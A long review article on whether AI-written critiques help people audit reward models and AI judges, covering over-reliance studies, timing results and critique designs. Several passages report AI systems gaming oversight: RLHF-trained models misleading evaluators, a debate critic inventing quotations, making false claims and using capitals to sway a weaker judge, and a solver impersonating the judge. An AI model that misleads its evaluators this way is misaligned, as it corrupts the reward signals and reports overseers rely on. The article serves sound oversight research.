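Because v_bal weights the four groups equally, it can also be higher when justifications lead a reader to catch fewer errors. For example, a reader might reject 80 of 100 wrong answers without any justification. After reading the justifications, the same reader might still reject 60 of those 80 and now reject 10 of the other 20, catching 70 errors instead of 80. Then v_TN is 60/80 = 0.75 and v_FP is 10/20 = 0.5. If the reader's judgements of right answers don't change, v_bal is (0.5 + 0.75 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 if the justifications had changed nothing.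 An auditor would therefore also need to know how many cases fall into each group.

Zhu and colleagues tested both conditions on 19 university students, using a model's answers to 40 competition-level maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use paper or a calculator. They judged correctly 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification.

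These percentages fit 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152. A difference of four judgements is too small to show that justifications hurt, but there is no sign that they helped, even though the conditions seem to favour them. Following a worked solution ought to be easier than solving a competition problem in one's head. The students had also passed an entrance test that required them to judge model answers with justifications and identify the faulty step in any wrong answer. But people who already score 84% have limited room to improve.

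Language models in the same role gained much more from the justification. Three small commercial models that had to reply immediately were right 55.0% of the time when shown only the answer and 84.8% when also shown the justification. When they could reason first, they were right 85.0% of the time from the answer alone. The justification apparently gave them little they could not work out themselves with more time, which resembles the result for practised raters in the DeepMind study.

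In this study, the model that answered the question also wrote the justifications, which defended its answer. Like the rationales that Shi and colleagues tested, these justifications most resemble the critique a judge writes when it approves an answer.

### Better models and more convincing errors

Zhu and colleagues used language models as the readers in the rest of their work. The models' agreement with the students, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for answers alone and 0.50 with justifications. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but it is usually considered moderate, so the remaining results only suggest how people would respond.

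The paper first follows two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. v_bal rose between the raw model and the finished one in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.13. These results are more favourable than the paper's conclusion that post-training does not consistently improve verifiability.

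The more worrying result came after preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on examples of preferred and rejected answers. After this stage, in all eight combinations, readers kept a smaller share of their correct rejections of wrong answers and came to accept a larger share of the right answers they had at first rejected. For Tulu on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the first share fell from 90% to 84% and the second rose from 39% to 53%. The justifications seem to have become more persuasive whether or not the answer was right. The answers also changed between stages, so the justifications may not explain the whole difference. Developers who train a reward model's critiques on readers' preferences should still check for the same effect.

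The researchers then compared seven models of different strength. More accurate models tended to have lower v_bal, mainly because readers missed their errors. These are three of the results on MMLU:

| Answering model | Accuracy | Wrong answers rejected with the justification, if first accepted | Wrong answers rejected with the justification, if first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 48% | 84% |
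| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5% | 28% |

Readers who had correctly rejected a wrong answer from Grok-4 changed their minds in about four cases out of five once they saw its justification.

The trend has exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama4-Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and also had the highest v_bal of the seven. Some of the figures are also less reliable because each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a model with 98% accuracy gives only about four wrong answers to test readers on. The MMLU figures are more reliable because Grok-4 got more than a quarter of those questions wrong.

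It is also unclear how much of the trend comes from the writing. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its wrong answers are mostly on hard ones, where a weaker reader would struggle with any justification. Sorting the cases by the reader's first judgement only partly adjusts for this. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving readers wrong answers to the same questions from a strong and a weak model. Someone auditing a reward faces the difficulty either way. As a judge improves, it is likely to stop making the easy errors, and reviewers have to find the rest in critiques of the answers that are hardest to check.

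## When a wrong critique persuades the reviewer

A wrong critique can mislead a reviewer by reporting a flaw that a sound answer doesn't have, defending a bad answer, or drawing attention to a minor flaw and away from a serious one.

Suppose a user asks what internal temperature makes chicken safe to eat, and the accepted figure is 74°C. One answer gives 74°C, but the critique wrongly gives the correct figure as 90°C, and the judge scores the answer 3 out of 10. A reviewer who believes the critique approves a score that is far too low. Another answer gives 55°C, the critique praises its precision, and the judge scores it 9. If the reviewer accepts that praise, they approve a score that is far too high. Now suppose the critique of the 55°C answer faults it only for not mentioning resting the meat, and the judge scores it 7. A reviewer who checks this criticism will find it fair, but the score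 is still far too high.

In each case the judge's error remains. A critique from a second model that comments on existing scores can also create a new error. If the judge had rightly given the 74°C answer a 9 and the second model had invented a flaw, a persuaded reviewer would lower a correct score.

### Human experiments with wrong explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. Half the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them hard to check. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, or both. ChatGPT had received the same passages and was right about 78% of the claims.

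Passages raised overall accuracy from 59% to 73%, and explanations raised it to 74%. The two kinds of help look equally good until the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right:

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

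People who accepted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. With 16 people in each group, each figure in the last column is based on only about 70 judgements, but the figures fit the over-reliance in the later and larger DeepMind experiment.

The explanations in this study always included a verdict, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared verdicts with and without reasons. They had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them feedback from an AI system and let them revise the rating. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false",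 and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a wrong explanation, which works like a critique defending a bad answer, raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, where a wrong explanation works like a critique that invents a flaw, the reported drops in belief are 1.72 points for the label and another 0.72 for the explanation. These drops may be overstated because the regression includes interaction terms. If the two figures are differences from the effects on false headlines, the drops are only about 1.0 and 0.4. In either case, the wrong explanation added to the harm done by the wrong label.

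The claim in the paper's title, that wrong explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. The researchers measured how far people moved their ratings, and people who already lean towards the truth have further to move when the explanation is wrong. The researchers also filtered the explanations for quality, so a typical wrong critique may be less persuasive.

A longer explanation can be more convincing even when the extra words add nothing useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw a long explanation, a short one, or just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24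 to 34. People were least confident in answers with only that sentence, more confident in those with short explanations, and most confident in those with long ones.

Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with none. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

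These people had little else to judge by. Many of the questions needed specialist knowledge, and for the rest the researchers had told people not to look anything up. When people overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's own answers to those questions. The result shows how readers treat a long explanation they cannot check, and a reviewer better able to check it might do better.

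None of these three studies tested a critique that makes a true but minor point. The closest evidence is Tufano and colleagues' code-review experiment, in which developers mostly commented on the lines GPT-4 had flagged and kept many of its comments about trivial issues.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. A separate survey at least a week earlier had asked about their attitudes to AI and automation, and these attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics detected more errors than people who favoured automation. They were also more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

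The researchers also randomly varied how much work a correction took. People who had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The suggestions came without reasons, so the experiment didn't test persuasive text, but the finding on workload probably applies to reward audits. A form that asks for a written justification only when the reviewer overturns a score makes approving a bad score less work than overturning it.

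### Training critics on approval

If developers reward a critic when readers approve of its critiques, a convincing false critique gets the same reward as a true one. Over many rounds of training, the critic could learn to write convincing critiques whether or not they are true.

The best-known evidence for this effect comes from answers rather than critiques. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and had people judge the models' output from before and after training. The models either answered a question about a long story and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

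Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of their wrong output. On the stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or obviously fallacious. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable.

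Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models did not receive the stories, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good, not answers that were correct. The model being trained received such short extracts that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. With a newer language model, full stories and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of reward hacking disappeared.

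Chandna and colleagues raise a serious objection to treating Wen and colleagues' study as representative of ordinary training, but they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. People did accept more wrong output from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The study therefore shows what can happen when a reward model can score only how an argument sounds, which is a realistic risk for a critic trained on the approval of readers who can't check its claims.

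*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) provides some direct evidence on critics, though the approval in it comes from language models rather than human reviewers. Of the several training methods compared, training on a language model's preferences between pairs of critiques produced a critic that wrote richer and more thorough analyses. However, its suggestions were often vague, and some of its critiques were incorrect or aimed at the wrong target.

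*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a critic that learns to convince. As the solver, one Gemini model wrote a solution to a maths problem. The same model then acted as the critic and argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the share that it was incorrect. A critic that persuaded the weaker model to cast six of its eight votes against a correct solution would receive a reward of 0.75.

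In early trials with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. The critic then learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely by the end. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction.

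The critic used worse tactics when the judge could not reason before voting. It easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and putting its claims in bold type and capitals.

Even so, training with a critic worked better than training without one. With the stronger judge, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic it stayed near its peak instead of falling. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. A critic can therefore improve a reward on average even if many of its individual critiques are unhelpful to an auditor.

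One remedy is to reward the critic only when it convinces the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this, but training was slow and the critic made little progress. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it only for that task.

Other training rewards can lead a critic to invent flaws or defend bad answers. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic of school maths answers with a reward based on how another model revised its answers after reading the critiques. One version of the reward made the critic too cautious, so the other model left wrong answers uncorrected. A version that rewarded successful corrections made the critic too aggressive, and its critiques still led the other model to abandon correct answers.

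Nobody appears to have trained a critic on people's approval and then measured whether reviewers who read its critiques miss more reward errors.

### Whether AI reviewers escape the problem

A developer might hand the audit to another AI model, which doesn't get tired. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether such models resist a persuasive explanation. Fourteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. These are the average results on the main set of 180 questions:

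| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats, but worked no better than a plain justification. Ratings of how rhetorical each technique sounded did not correlate with its effect. A reviewer who watches only for pushy language would therefore miss most of the problem.

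The judges rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. There are two possible reasons they accepted more wrong answers, and each has a different remedy. They may have lowered their standard for accepting any answer, while still ranking answers as well as before. Or they may have kept the same standard but become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately. Let w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and v the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

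d′ = z(w) − z(v) and c = ½ [z(w) + z(v)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling right from wrong. A lower c means that it has a lower bar for acceptance. For the averages in the table, adding a plain justification takes c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ goes from 0.54 to 0.61.

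Calculating both measures for each judge gave the same pattern. The bar fell clearly, by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, but the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

If a judge has only become too willing to accept answers, a developer can in principle correct this by telling it to be stricter, but being stricter can't restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues told ten judges to decide conservatively, which increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average. The instruction worked very well for one Gemma model and not at all for one InternVL model, so a developer would have to test it on their own judge.

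Persuasive explanations sometimes misled the judges even when they knew the subject. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, they rejected 84% of wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Empty text that looked like an explanation did not make them more accepting, which suggests that the content of the explanations mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations, but Luna became too accepting on another set of images.

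The explanations all supported the answer, so the study provides evidence about critiques that defend a bad answer. A critique that invents a flaw would instead pressure an AI reviewer to reject the answer, as happened to the weaker judge in the debate experiment.

### When reviewers reject a wrong critique

Wrong critiques don't always mislead reviewers much. In the planted-flaw test by Saunders and colleagues, about the same share of labelers' critiques were valid with the model's suggestions as without them. Contractors working with CriticGPT deleted many of its false claims. Even in the study by Si and colleagues, people reached the right answer about a third of the time when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

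People who spotted a wrong explanation usually did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. One claim stated that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but its explanation said that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can see the mistake in a few seconds without knowing anything about Hughes.

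Danry and colleagues similarly found that wrong explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less persuasive when the stated reason would not have proved the verdict even if it were true. For instance, one false headline was about the television network Newsmax's plans to expand. The explanation for judging it true was that the network supported Donald Trump and had hired a former campaign manager. Neither fact shows that the network planned to expand, and a careful reader can see this without looking anything up.

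The cost of checking probably explains much of the difference between these cases and the worse ones. A reviewer who weighs effort against benefit will check a claim only if

p × L > k,

where p is the chance that the claim is false, L is the harm from letting it pass, and k is the cost of checking. If a false claim does 20 minutes' worth of harm and takes 2 minutes to check, checking is worthwhile when more than 10% of such claims are false. A reviewer would check a judge that is wrong 22% of the time but not one that is wrong 5% of the time, and would then miss every convincing error the better judge makes.

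This simple model fits Beck and colleagues' finding that extra work led to fewer corrections. It also suggests why the Wikipedia passages didn't cancel the effect of ChatGPT's wrong explanations, since the ten passages for each claim came to nearly 1,900 words. When people who saw both rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% of their reasons drew on the passages, so the evidence was useful to those who used it. But accuracy on the claims ChatGPT explained wrongly was only 43%, and the improvement over seeing the explanation alone could have been due to chance.

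Expertise makes a critique easier to check, because an expert may see at once that a claim is false. It also affects how much a reviewer can gain from a critique. In tests on code and logic puzzles, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same holds for people, the reviewers who gain most from a critic are those least able to notice its mistakes. Feeling knowledgeable did not protect people in the headline study, where those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were more likely to believe a false headline after a wrong explanation.

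A quick check protects a reviewer from a wrong critique only if the critique would fail it. The programmers recruited by Wen and colleagues could run the code and write their own tests, but they usually wrote only two or three simple ones. The researchers had imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test. A critic trained on reviewers' approval could learn to pass their usual checks in the same way.

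## Whether critiques make review faster

Critiques that don't raise the share of errors reviewers catch could still be useful if they let reviewers check more verdicts in the same time. A critique saves time when it points to a flaw that the reviewer would otherwise have to search for, but the reviewer also has to read it and check its claims. Hallucinated flaws waste the most time, because the reviewer still has to search the answer after rejecting them.

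Reading a critique probably takes less time than checking it. McAleese and colleagues report that in CriticGPT's training data, model-written critiques of code with inserted bugs averaged 310 tokens (words or pieces of words), the contractors' critiques averaged 126, and the answers under review averaged 396. Even a critique nearly as long as the answer takes only a minute or two to read, but checking three claims about an unfamiliar software library can take much longer.

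### Errors caught per hour

Let e be the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, q₀ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and t the average number of minutes spent on a verdict. Then

errors caught per hour = 60 × e × q₀ / t.

A critique raises this figure only if it increases q₀ by a larger proportion than t.

Suppose 10% of a reward model's verdicts are wrong. Without critiques, a reviewer spends 2 minutes reading each answer and 4 minutes searching it for mistakes, and catches half of the wrong verdicts. With critiques, the search takes 2 minutes, but the reviewer also spends 1 minute reading the critique and 1 minute checking each of its three claims. The reviewer then catches 60% of the wrong verdicts.

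| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per verdict | 6 | 8 |
| Verdicts reviewed per hour | 10 | 7.5 |
| Wrong verdicts among them | 1 | 0.75 |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 60% |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The critiques raise the catch rate by a fifth but lengthen the review by a third, so the reviewer catches fewer errors per hour. To catch as many per hour as without critiques, the reviewer would have to finish a review with critiques in 7.2 minutes or less.

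If a developer must check every one of 1,000 verdicts, the catch rate may matter more than the hourly figure. But training usually produces far more verdicts than anyone can read, so reviewers' time is the limit. The hourly figure also ignores correct verdicts that reviewers overturn, so a reviewer who rejected every verdict after ten seconds would score extremely well.

### Timing results from nearby tasks

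No known study from 2025 or 2026 has compared how long reviewers take to check a judge's verdicts with and without its rationales, so the claim that critiques speed up the review of rewards is untested. The available timings come from other kinds of review.

In the flaw-finding experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques made no appreciable difference to how long labelers took. The researchers' earlier trial gives exact times, from which the last column follows:

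| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws listed per summary | Flaws listed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 12.6 |

The differences in time could be due to chance, so the higher hourly rate comes from labelers listing more flaws, some of which may be invalid or trivial. The planted flaws are a better test. Labelers found them 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. If critiques also left the time per misleading summary unchanged, labelers found about two-thirds more planted flaws per hour. This is encouraging, but these passages are long, and pointing to a flaw saves less searching in shorter ones.

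Critiques did make labelers faster when they compared two answers instead, but the paper doesn't report how much time they saved, and model-written critiques didn't clearly improve accuracy. The researchers also tried adding quotations that labelers could click to find the relevant passage, which saved a little under a minute. Simply highlighting the wording that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much.

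In their CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues report that contractors took a median of about fifty minutes per critique, but they did not publish a comparison of times with and without CriticGPT's help. A pre-filled draft saves typing but gives the contractor more claims to check, so it could make review faster or slower.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing how fast reviewers work with a bare label and with specific reasons. In the study, 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judged 2,400 posts each. For a third of the posts, they saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the rule that the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw tags on the words that broke the rule, such as the name of the targeted group and the insult.

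Tagging the words saved moderators 1.34 seconds out of about 18, or 7.4%, while naming the rule saved no time. The tags did not significantly change accuracy, even on posts whose explanation was wrong. If accuracy stays the same, moderators would catch about 8% more errors per hour. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had used the tags consistently, and 8% said they had used the rules consistently.

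People produced these tags because the best available model was too unreliable, and the researchers set the share of wrong explanations at 10%. The moderators also knew their policies well and the posts were short, so the tags could save them little searching time. A critique of a long answer could save more time, but it would take longer to check.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

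In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, a task fairly similar to checking a reward. When a GPT-4 system had already marked errors, they took 52 seconds per passage instead of 58. The paper emphasises a much larger reduction, from 71 to 31 seconds per marked error.

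Most of that larger saving comes from counting the AI's marks as the translators' output, so a reviewer who approved every mark without reading it would appear even faster. The AI supplied an average of 1.51 marks per passage, and the translators' final versions contained 1.63. Translators working alone made 0.45. At 58 seconds per passage, 0.45 marks works out to nearly 130 seconds per mark, so the paper's figure of 71 must come from a different calculation.

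The researchers also planted errors that the AI left unmarked. In one, a phrase about someone having "postponed" a meeting became a phrase about squirrels. Translators marked 71% of these errors with the AI's help and 56% without it. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original only 76% of the time with help, compared with 86% without it. If the average times also apply to these passages, help raised the number of planted errors marked per hour by about 40% but left the number reflected in the score per hour almost unchanged, and the score is the more relevant outcome for auditing a reward.

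The researchers also found that they saved up to 24% of the budget by not showing people the translations in which the AI had found no errors, and the ranking of translation systems stayed almost the same. But an audit that skipped the answers in which a judge had found no fault would miss the errors that training is most likely to amplify.

### Checking an AI agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

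In the first study, people used the system's ordinary record of its actions, which many found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

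The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short written justification linked to screenshots (the citation design), and a specification of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Two-thirds of the outputs were wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures, first for that mix and then for a more typical audit in which 10% of outputs are wrong.

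| Summary | Wrong outputs caught | Seconds on a wrong output | Seconds on a right output | Errors caught per hour, two-thirds wrong | Errors caught per hour, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 | 320 | 2.4 | 0.43 |
| Citation | 52% | 294 | 574 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| Specification | 65% | 542 | 492 | 3.0 | 0.47 |

The citation design catches the most errors per hour when most outputs are wrong, but the fewest when 10% are. People using it handled wrong outputs quickly but took longest over right ones, and most of a good judge's verdicts are right. These numbers are not a sound basis for choosing a design, because each design had its own three tasks and people were thinking aloud. But the ranking depends on how many outputs are wrong, so a timing study needs a realistic share of errors.

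The third study tested a new interface against a copy of the ordinary one. The new interface combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence for each. When people correctly identified a wrong output, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one, though the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. Across all outputs, the averages were 221 and 233 seconds.

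Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface. The two extra correct judgements were about right outputs that people using the old interface had rejected. Errors caught per hour rose from about 4.2 to 4.4 only because the reviews were slightly shorter.

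People were also more confident when they accepted a wrong output, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. In an audit, a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The new design may have contributed to this misplaced confidence because it relied on the agent's own account, showing a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A critique can mislead reviewers in the same way when the judge wrongly assesses an answer as meeting a requirement.

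### When people think checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, much like the reviewer who checks a claim only if p × L > k. They also consider a third option, judging the answer from scratch.

Suppose a reviewer would spend up to 5 minutes to avoid p × L, the expected harm from accepting the verdict unchecked, and judging from scratch takes 12 minutes. If the critique takes 2 minutes to check, the reviewer will check it. If it takes 10, the reviewer will accept the verdict unchecked. If judging from scratch takes only 2 minutes, the critique saves no time.

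The researchers tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer. The paper calls any acceptance of a wrong suggestion over-reliance, without comparing it with the errors people make unaided. Paths that took less effort to check reduced these mistakes more than written directions such as "left, up, right, up" did. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced them. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, by contrast, a bonus did not prevent over-reliance,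 perhaps because checking a fact still took too much work.

A later experiment also suggests that making reasoning easier to check can save time. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who checked a model's reasoning in an interactive graph took an average of 57.9 seconds per question, compared with 64.7 seconds for those who read it as ordinary text, and they located the faulty step more accurately. But both groups saw the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are faster with it than without it.

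Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They classified 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

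The pattern is striking, but it depends partly on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations were verifiable. For multiple-choice questions about long texts, for example, they counted an AI's written reasons as verifiable in a study where people could interact with the AI, but not in one where they couldn't.

Fok and Weld also argue that when someone has to make a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters much less than whether they can verify it. This applies to a reviewer checking one score, who can use a true criticism even if it didn't produce the score. They exclude audits of the model itself, where faithfulness still matters.

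The maze experiments gave explanations an important advantage, because every wrong suggestion had a visible fault, such as a path through a wall. A critique that omits a flaw gives the reviewer no comparable sign of the error. Fok and Weld note that even a visibly wrong path doesn't show that the maze has no solution, and that someone who rejects a wrong explanation may have to solve the problem from scratch and so save no time.

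They also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, so they expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Pairwise rewards pose a similar problem, because a critique may correctly identify a fault in the rejected answer, but the reviewer still has to search the preferred answer for a worse fault.

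## Ways to make a critique easier to check

If reviewers skip checks that take too much effort, a developer can try to make checking easier. Researchers have tried changing what a critique contains, changing when the reviewer sees it, and choosing more carefully which verdicts people review.

### Evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues, who found that judges wrote reasons to justify preferences between near-identical summaries, designed a procedure to prevent this. They call it Proof-Before-Preference, and it has three steps:

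1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It may not state a preference, and it cannot edit the notes later.
2. Using only these locked notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are added up, normally with equal weights, and the higher total wins. The judge then justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

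If a critique scored each summary on several criteria, quoted a passage to support each score, and chose the summary with the higher total, a reviewer could see how much each reason matters. Suppose summary A scores 4, 3, 5 and 4, a total of 16, and summary B scores 4, 4, 3 and 4, a total of 15. The reviewer finds that the passage quoted to support A's 5 for conciseness is repetitive, and lowers that score to 3. A's total falls to 14, so B wins. With an ordinary critique, the reviewer could see that one reason was bad but not whether it had decided the verdict.

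Tapwal and colleagues showed five judges swapped labels, then the correct ones, and counted how often the verdict changed. It changed in 76% to 85% of cases with a plain prompt, 76% to 82% with a prompt that only listed the four criteria, and 5% to 22% with locked notes. When the researchers padded one summary, 30% to 55% of explanations fitted the planted cue under the plain prompt, compared with 15% to 26% with locked notes.

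Part of this stability comes from ties. With locked notes and no labels, the judges rated 82% to 94% of pairs as ties. That is the right answer for these paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always answers "tie" has few preferences to revise. The experiment doesn't show whether the procedure would still detect a real difference in quality.

The judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label can still influence which passages it quotes. If the judge overlooks a false date, it will lock notes that omit the date and calculate a high score from them. Quotations can also make a bad note more convincing, as they did with ChatGPT's wrong explanations in the study by Si and colleagues. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it supports the note.

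### Adding information the writer did not have

Zhu and colleagues rewrote models' justifications without changing their answers. They then measured balanced verifiability, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Their method for mathematics, reflect-and-rephrase, compares a solution with several other attempts at the same problem. A language model identifies where the attempts differ, then rewrites the justification to mark those points as uncertain. In the streaming subscriptions example, the answer, a saving of $42, would stay the same, but the rewritten justification would include a warning that other attempts had counted $10 for each service.

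Oracle-rephrase, used for factual questions, splits a justification into separate claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each one correct, incorrect or not verifiable. It then rewrites the justification to flag the doubtful claims where they occur.

The table gives the range of changes in balanced verifiability for answers by three small models, on two benchmarks of each kind.

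| Change to the justification | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.037 |
| Formal, clearer wording | −0.040 to +0.028 | −0.011 to +0.029 |
| Simpler language | −0.080 to +0.020 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing only the style had no consistent benefit, and all three style changes lowered the score on school maths problems for every model. Comparing attempts helped in mathematics, mostly by exposing wrong answers. It did not reliably help with facts, perhaps because a model can repeat the same false claim in every attempt. The researchers also tried making the least confident answers sound less certain, but this worked no better than hedging every answer.

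Oracle-rephrase depends on a checker with more knowledge than the writer. A developer with such a checker could let it overrule the judge directly, and a reader who just trusted the checker's flags would also score well. Reflect-and-rephrase may be more practical for reward models, because those that average many critiques already produce the alternatives it needs. Showing reviewers where those critiques disagree would take little extra work.

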